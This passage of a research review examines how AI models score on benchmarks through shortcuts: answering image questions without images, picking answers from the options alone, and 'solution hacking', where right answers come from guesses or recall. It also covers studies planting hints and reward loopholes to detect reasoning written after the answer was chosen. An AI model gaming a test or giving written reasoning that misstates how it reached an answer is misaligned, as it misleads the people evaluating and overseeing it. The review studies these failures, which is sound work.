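mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model behaves as if it has an image, it uses hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. A simpler possibility is that the instruction to guess makes the model more cautious or less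 thorough. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, and then discard the questions it gets right, will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions.

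A model can therefore score high on ReXVQA using only the text of the questions. The radiologists, and probably the frontier models, had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so they may not have relied on the same cues.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The mirage score gives models credit for luck. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without, which is a mirage score of 75%. If each question has four options, random guessing would score 25%. The model is therefore 35 points above chance with images and 20 points above chance without them, so only 20/35, or 57%, of its above-chance accuracy survives. In general,

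corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to a small vision-language model. Two benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, had similar raw ratios of 83% and 85%, but their corrected scores were 27% and 66%.

Correcting for chance matters most for yes/no questions, where guessing would score 50%. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on yes/no questions from three medical benchmarks. Average accuracy was 76.2% with the image and 54.4% without it. The models therefore kept 71% of their raw accuracy without the image, but only about 17% of their accuracy above chance.

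Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to apply the correction to three models on three of their benchmarks. By their description, MMMU-Pro questions had four options and the others had five. The last two columns are calculated from their figures:

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
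| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

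The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three with images and the least accurate without them. Two of its mirage scores are below 50%, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The figures without images come from the first step of the cleaning method described below, which may have been a separate run.

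Random guessing can also be too low a baseline, because some answers are more common than others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that three models without images answered 3 to every question in one task and scored 43%. In another task, they answered 0 to every question and scored 51%. In one multiple-choice test, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images by always choosing the third option.

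### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that require the image:

1. Run every model on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, then remove the questions it can answer as well.
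4. Run the models on the remaining questions with images.

Applied to the three models in the table without the optional step, the method removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

Much of this could be luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options it is 58%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half the questions from a benchmark whose text contained no clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues also note that the rankings changed on two benchmarks. But the models that swapped places, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished only one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, so the new order may also be luck.

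The accuracies after cleaning are more informative. Every model had answered every remaining question incorrectly without the image, so a model that ignored images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The three models scored 67% to 73% on MMMU-Pro, which is strong evidence that they used the images. They scored 15% to 23% on MicroVQA, about the same as guessing. They may have been unable to interpret those images, but the remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have wrong answer keys. The Hard items that Gururangan and colleagues selected in a similar way had the same ambiguity.

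### Medical questions without the scan

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used diagnostic questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short patient description with one or more images. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged the JAMA questions to be mostly solvable from the text, so a competent doctor's accuracy would probably also drop only slightly without the images.

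The researchers then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. The text of such a question may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the better response.

When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With the image it rose to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out. If GPT-5 could answer from the question alone, it should still have picked the right option from among unrelated ones. The useful information must therefore have been in the original set of options, either because the right one stood out or because GPT-5 had memorized the set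 and its answer. Shuffling the options lowered accuracy to 32.0%, a difference of only ten questions, which is weak evidence that the model relied on their order.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured the effect of specific wording cues. They first tested 13 configurations of open models on six medical benchmarks, with different parts of each question removed:

| Input | Average accuracy |
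|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Guessing would score roughly 20%, so about four fifths of the above-chance accuracy survived without the image.

They then looked for questions with one of three flaws that guides to writing exams warn about, and had GPT-5.4 edit the options to remove the flaw while keeping the correct answer and its medical meaning. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid. This is how much the edits lowered accuracy:

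| Cue removed | Questions | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is longer or more specific than the others | 306 | 6.6 points |
| Only the correct option mentions something like a location or direction | 101 | 4.8 points |
| A wrong option gives itself away with a word like "always" or "never" | 101 | 3.5 points |

After the edits for length, models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This suggests that the cue itself mattered, since edits that only made the questions confusing should have spread the errors more evenly. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer wrong option may also be more plausible. The effects are also modest, and the researchers measured them on questions chosen for having the flaw, so these three cues can explain only a small part of the 54% that models scored without images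 across all questions.

Wang and colleagues also selected and repaired 1,000 questions to make a harder benchmark. Models score 5.2% on it without the image and 26.6% with the image. The 5.2% is far below chance, probably because the selection favoured questions on which the text misleads models. The researchers classified 70 errors on this benchmark and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the question or its data.

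### Training on the test set

A model may fail to use a pattern in a benchmark just because it hasn't learned the pattern yet. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that, before releasing a benchmark, designers train a simple model on it. The designers split the questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so that every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it.

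They compared these scores with those of the same model, Qwen2-7B, before training. It had no images or videos in either case:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The questions in CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, which test spatial understanding, are generated from templates, and their answers follow strong patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench, the book is the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions about whether a book or another object is closer. Brown and colleagues used a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, to identify such patterns. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object.

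Models can learn these patterns from training data made with the same templates. After training on 10,000 such questions, the video model LLaVA-Video-7B gained 20.4 points on VSI-Bench with the videos and 18.8 points without them. Most of the gain could therefore have come from learning the patterns. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the benchmark's questions, mainly the guessable ones. On the remaining questions, the trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them.

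Training Qwen2-7B on the test questions of MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, added almost nothing to its score. Yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, and larger language models score higher without images. This suggests that correct answers without the image come mostly from background knowledge, although a stronger model than Qwen2-7B might have found more patterns to learn.

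### Choosing an answer without the question

Models can beat chance on some multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On held-out questions, it scored 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may make them easier to tell apart from the correct one. On a ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, the model scored 51% without the question or the image.

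Larger models can answer some multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, even with no special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all 12 models beat guessing. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science.

The models' written reasoning suggests a mixture of strategies, though it may not fully reflect how they chose. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

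Other answers required more skill, as models often tried to reconstruct the missing question from the options. On ARC, the reconstruction matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly. Reconstructing a question usually takes knowledge of the subject, so it isn't a shallow heuristic, even though it defeats the purpose of the test.

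### Four explanations

A model can answer correctly without the image for at least four reasons, and they have different implications:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording cues | The correct option is the longest | Accuracy falls when an editor removes the cue but keeps the meaning |
| Background knowledge | The question asks for the height of a refrigerator | Larger language models do better, and training on the rest of the test adds little |
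| Memorised test items | The question and its answer were in the training data | Accuracy falls on new, unpublished questions of the same kind |
| Legitimate inference | The patient's history points to one disease | Experts can also answer from the text |

All four are a problem for a benchmark meant to measure vision, but only wording cues are direct evidence of reliance on shallow local cues. A doctor who diagnoses from the patient's history is doing the job properly, and knowing how tall refrigerators usually are is useful outside the test.

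The explanations can also be hard to tell apart. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that yes/no medical questions are mostly about abnormalities that are present, so a model can do well by answering "yes" whenever a question mentions one. This is a wording cue, but it resembles the reasonable inference that people usually ask about a finding because they suspect it. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two benchmarks. The name may have helped the model recall particular questions, or only the kinds of answer the benchmark tends to have.

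*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found no evidence that memorisation alone explained the success of four earlier language models on tests that showed only the answer options. For most of the image benchmarks, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes.

### When the image is there

Like the partial-input baselines for inference, these experiments don't show that a model ignores an image it receives. A model that scores 45% without images and 60% with them might use the image for all its correct answers in the second test, including those it could have guessed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether it did. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and Asadi told Live Science that models are "very good at interpreting images" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze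 medical scans could fabricate their findings*).

The same caution applies to options-only tests. Balepur and Rudinger (*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, 2024) built a set of 820 questions to test whether models over-rely on cues in the options. Twelve language models showed no such over-reliance when given both the question and the options.

Replacing an image is a better test of whether a model uses it than removing it. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of brittleness, but GPT-5 must have used the new image in many of these cases, because a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero.

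Ye and colleagues built a stricter version of this test from pairs of graphs. In one pair, the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is −1 in the first graph and 6 in the second. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both graphs, so a model that ignores the graphs and always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero. On a similar set, where the question names the point, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 45.5% of the pairs right.

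They also trained this model on geometry problems with a grey rectangle in place of every diagram. Its accuracy on new problems with real diagrams rose by 12.5 points, about half of the 23.8 points it gained from training with the diagrams. When they removed the diagrams from the test problems, almost all of the improvement disappeared, so the model was using the diagrams even though it had learned to solve the problems without them.

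Models use images more for some subjects than for others. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali et al., 2026) tested four small models after replacing each test image with a similar-looking one. Accuracy fell by 48 to 61 points on general benchmarks but by at most 6.5 on medical ones. This is some of the best evidence that models with good general vision make little use of medical images. The test may exaggerate the difference, because two similar scans can have the same correct answer. Having clinicians confirm that each replacement changes the answer would show how much of the gap is real.

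## How models reach their correct answers

A model given the whole question, including any image, can still reach the right answer by a method its examiners would reject. Most scores don't reveal this, because they depend only on the final answer. Researchers therefore read the solutions models write, or reword problems so that the same reasoning still works but familiar phrasing no longer helps.

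### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for solutions that reach the correct answer but, at an essential step, substitute a shortcut for the ability that the problem is meant to test. They ask three questions about each solution:

1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the tested ability, or exercise it in another way that experts would accept?
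3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

In one chemistry problem, the task was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, checked that it fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. On another problem, a model first derived an equation for the masses of a salt's two parts, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count that solution as clean, although it also involved trying a candidate.

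Recall was the most common kind of hack outside mathematics. In one physics problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose unstretched length is zero. It got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. A few words of the problem may have been enough to trigger this recall, which is close to what critics mean by reliance on familiar phrases.

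### Counting hacked solutions

The researchers needed an automatic judge to count hacks in thousands of solutions. They first used a single model as the auditor, then picked 107 solutions it had flagged and 193 it had not. PhD-level experts labelled these solutions, one expert per solution, without knowing the auditor's verdicts. The experts labelled 35% of the solutions as hacks, but this figure isn't an estimate of how common hacking is, because the researchers had deliberately included extra flagged solutions.

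The final judge is a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decides by majority vote. No model votes on its own solutions, which are flagged only if both other models vote to flag them. The panel is given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. It agreed with the experts on 75% of the solutions, whereas labeling every solution clean would have matched their judgments on about 65%.

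The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, which the definition excludes. The models tested on the textbook problems were also stronger as a group than those tested on the harder problems. With only the strongest current version of each model family, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, so the increase is smaller but still large.

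The researchers also calculated derivation-adjusted accuracy, which gives credit only for correct answers that the panel did not flag. These are some of the results for the contest and HLE problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
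| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Across all eleven models, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers were flagged. Ren and colleagues say this share grows steeply as models get weaker, but the trend depends mostly on the two weakest models. GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower share than GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 was more than twice as accurate. GPT-4.1's 44.1% is based on only about 30 correct answers.

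Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. On a smaller set of problems, the share of all solutions that were flagged fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 20.4% for version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for version 4.8.

### Whether the figures are lower bounds

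Ren and colleagues describe all their hacking figures as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged. It caught 61% of the solutions that experts called hacks and flagged 17% of those they called clean. If the true share of hacks is p, a judge with these error rates will on average flag

flagged share = 0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

The share of solutions the judge flags matches the true share of hacks when the true share is about 30%. Below that, the judge overstates hacking. It would flag 17% of solutions from a model that never hacked, and 21% if the true share were 10%. In the experts' sample, the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false flags only because hacks made up 35% of the sample. The flagged share therefore can't be assumed to be a lower bound on hacking for every model, least of all for models with low figures.

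The 17% rate of false flags probably doesn't apply everywhere, though. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to the textbook problems, so even if every one of those flags was wrong, its rate of false flags there was no more than about 2%. If the judge had that rate and still caught 61% of hacks, it would overstate hacking only if the true share were below about 5%. The experts' sample included extra flagged solutions, which probably made false flags look more common than they are but would also make the judge look better at catching hacks. Nobody has measured the error rates separately for each model and level of difficulty.

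A separate calculation does suggest that the first auditor undercounted hacks, at least on average. The researchers used the experts' labels to correct its verdicts on the three panel models' solutions. The estimated share of hacks rose from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics, and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. But this correction treats every expert label as right, so any unflagged solution that an expert wrongly called a hack counted as one the auditor had missed.

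### Six consecutive primes

Ren and colleagues' main example of a hack is a model's solution to a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. The researchers object that the model searched for the answer instead of using the intended number theory, and that it verified only that the primes match the product.

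Matching the product is enough for this problem because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. If six primes multiply to the given number, no other set of primes can. The solution therefore shows that its answer is correct, and arguably passes the third of the researchers' questions. The method isn't a shallow heuristic either, because it would work for any product of six consecutive primes of this size. At most, one could object that the examiner did not want this method.

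This objection doesn't apply to most of the other hacks. Numerical search and enumeration made up about 16% of the hacks in mathematics, 6% in chemistry and 2% in physics. The panel classified far more as guesses at a formula or an answer. These categories are rough, since the first auditor and the experts often disagreed about which kind of shortcut a solution used. Still, one model checked a remembered formula on three small cases and then applied it to a case with 1,038 points without showing that the formula holds there.

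### Asking for a proper derivation

If models take shortcuts only when they can't solve a problem properly, forbidding shortcuts should lower their accuracy but leave their derivation-adjusted accuracy about the same. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three panel models. In their strictest instruction, they told the model to name its method first, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. In a milder one, they told it that only reasoning from which the answer must follow would earn credit, but allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method.

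| Instruction | Accuracy | All solutions flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Milder | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The strictest instruction lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Fewer correct answers of the kind the panel flags accounted for 4.8 of those points, and fewer correct answers it considers clean accounted for the other 3.4, so the instruction also suppressed some legitimate solutions. The milder instruction nearly halved the share of flagged solutions without lowering derivation-adjusted accuracy.

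The researchers conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had hacked, since otherwise they would have replaced them with proper derivations. That is plausible for the hardest questions. On contest mathematics, however, a third instruction raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly. Another weakness of the experiment is that the same expert labels shaped both the instructions and the panel, so a model that followed the instructions may partly have learned to write solutions that the panel rates highly.

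### The rules behind correct grids

A model's method is easier to judge when the task is to find a rule and the model has to state it. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside" and "above". They asked the models for both the new grid and the rule, then classified the rules by hand.

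In one puzzle, the solver should keep only the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but only because the models received the colours as numbers from 0 to 9, and those numbers happened to fit the rule.

With grids in this form, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers, but even counting all of those as unintended would leave the human share just below o3's. The comparison is still uneven because people saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no colour numbers to mislead them.

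When the puzzles were shown as images, o3's accuracy fell to 29%, yet it stated the intended rule for 40% of them. Gemini's accuracy was 6%, and it stated the intended rule for 24%. Accuracy therefore understated the models' grasp of the rules with images, whereas it overstated their grasp when the puzzles were given as numbers.

Several rules can fit three examples, and solving one new grid may not show which rule a model used. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A partly correct rule would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that applied the right rule correctly on 90% of grids would complete all ten only 35% of the time.

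Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles. The share of puzzles it solved completely rose from 2% with three examples per puzzle to 58% with 24.

### Committing to an answer early

A model may choose its answer first and compose the reasoning afterwards, so its written solution can misrepresent how it found the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, try to detect this from the model's probabilities. They cut off the written reasoning after each step, prompt the model for an answer, and measure how strongly its probabilities concentrate on a few possibilities. Strong concentration near the start suggests that the later steps contributed little to the answer.

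Researchers planted shortcuts in models' tasks so that they would have known examples to detect. They told a model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was always correct. In other experiments, they trained a model on problems whose question number was the answer, or rewarded it for any answer divisible by 5. They counted a solution as a shortcut if its answer passed with the planted hint or loophole and failed without it.

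On mathematics problems, the method scored Qwen2.5-3B's shortcut solutions above its honest ones 78% of the time for the professor's hint and 87% of the time for the hidden question number, where guessing would give 50%. For the professor's hint on programming problems, the figure was only 64%. The method did better than GPT-4o, which was given only the written reasoning. But these are small models with planted shortcuts, and the researchers chose hard mathematics problems. A model may also commit to an answer early because the question is easy for it, so early commitment would be much weaker evidence of a shortcut on easy questions.

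### Reworded problems

Changing a problem's surface details tests a model's method without relying on its written reasoning. The best-known such test is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In another part of the study, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

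Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the experiment with new names and numbers on 20 of the models. They used a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight models. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this made the change insignificant in four of the eight. Those four models may have had trouble with arithmetic rather than with unfamiliar wording.

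This weakens the original conclusion, but it does not show that the other models were unaffected, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop reliably. All 20 models are also old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Recent frontier models mostly handle such changes well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* used the same 100 problems and found that rewording had little effect on the stronger models, although they often tried to answer questions with impossible premises. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which tests models on short programs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% with the original inputs and 99.4% with changed ones. Most open-weight models did worse with the changed inputs.

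Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the letters of each word or interleaved two problems. They almost always told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two of the open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts.

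The large drops are weak evidence that models rely on familiar wording. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so a model may fail to unscramble a problem it could otherwise solve. Gemini scored 99% on one set of problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid and 65% when it ran up and down, although the mathematics was identical.

Typing errors are a partial exception to the good results for frontier models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in reasoning mode by an average of 15 points. The much more drastic scrambling had a smaller effect, possibly because a reader can undo it exactly, whereas a typing error may destroy information.

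### One problem with different numbers

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, studied variations on a single problem, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of values for N and M and almost always wrong with another.

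The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are. The models answered these reliably whatever the numbers, so they could read the problem, add, and count Alice as a girl. A model that forgot Alice and answered M would have been wrong for every pair of numbers. The swings in accuracy therefore suggest that the models were not following one shallow rule, and that the particular numbers affected whether they worked out the relationship.

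Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did much better on average, but their results still fluctuated strongly on some versions of the problem. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have learned the problem itself. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on data about the problem, it went from almost no correct answers to strong results on all the variations. Changing the numbers can therefore reveal that a model has memorised an answer, but a model that has memorised the template can still pass.

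### Replacing the right option

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. Its words had no connection with the question, so a model could not choose it by association. The accuracy of 16 models fell by 10% to 93%, and several scored below chance. Models trained to reason showed much smaller drops.

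The scores below chance may not come from memory of the original questions. *None of the Others* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, points out that "none of the others" is rarely correct in ordinary exams. A model may have learned to avoid that option, which would be another shallow heuristic. Adding the phrase as a wrong option to unchanged questions would show how often models choose it when it is wrong, but not whether they avoid it when it is correct.

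Comparing public and private questions helps more, because an aversion to the phrase should affect both equally. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found larger drops on MMLU, a public benchmark, than on a private set of exam questions. This suggests that memorisation explains part of the effect.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Most of this research examines whether models deserve credit for their correct answers, but *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models are at fault when their answers are marked wrong. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and 19 to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

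GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after reviewers corrected the question set. However, the reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed in an earlier run, and they removed 86 of the 202 physics questions as faulty. The model's original score amounts to about 95 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116 questions. Removing questions that it had failed can therefore account for the entire rise, while any faulty questions that it had passed stayed in.

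Two of the other benchmarks provide stronger evidence, because experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired most of the faulty ones. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of research-style problems, the published score was 32.3%. The reviewers wrote their own reference answers for 56 of its 70 problems, and the model scored 82.6% on those problems before any wording was repaired. After repairs and two exclusions, it scored 87.5%.

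Low scores on these benchmarks thus greatly understated how often the model can reach the right answer. The scores don't show how the model reached its answers, because Ansari and colleagues graded only final answers and would have given full credit to a hacked solution. Success on such questions also doesn't amount to research ability, since the team's agents did not fully solve any of the open physics problems they tried.

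If many more of the hardest questions are faulty than the hacking study found, some of the apparent hacking on HLE may be a response to those faults. The study's experts noticed faults in only about 3% of the problems they sampled, whereas Ansari and colleagues found them in 43% of HLE's text-only physics questions. On two of the faulty problems in the hacking study, the first auditor wrongly flagged a solution whose odd steps were the model's response to an unsolvable problem.

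Some of the model's genuine errors seem to come from applying a familiar procedure to a question that calls for a different one. One question asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams used in particle physics. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. Physicists normally divide by these factors, which may be why the model used the reciprocals.

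## Simple rules as a description of language models

The tests described so far each look for one suspected rule. Some researchers have been more ambitious and tried to reproduce a language model's behaviour on ordinary text with a list of simple rules, or to find such rules in its internal computation. If a short list of rules could replace the model, there would be little reason to think the model does anything deeper.

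### Keeping, dropping or ignoring each token

An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. An n-gram model, the classical kind of language model, predicts the next token by counting. If "once upon a" appears 1,000 times in its training text and "time" follows it 990 times, the model gives "time" a probability of 99%.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well such counts can reproduce the predictions of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each of Nguyen's rules takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and does one of three things with each: keeps it, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then looks for the resulting pattern in the training text and counts what comes next:

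probability of token t = (times the pattern occurs followed by t) / (times the pattern occurs followed by any token)

Take the context "the tired dog", where the next word might be "slept". This table shows three of the possible rules, with invented counts:

| What the rule does with "tired" | Pattern | Occurrences | Followed by "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | the tired dog | 10 | 6 | 60% |
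| Drops it | the dog | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
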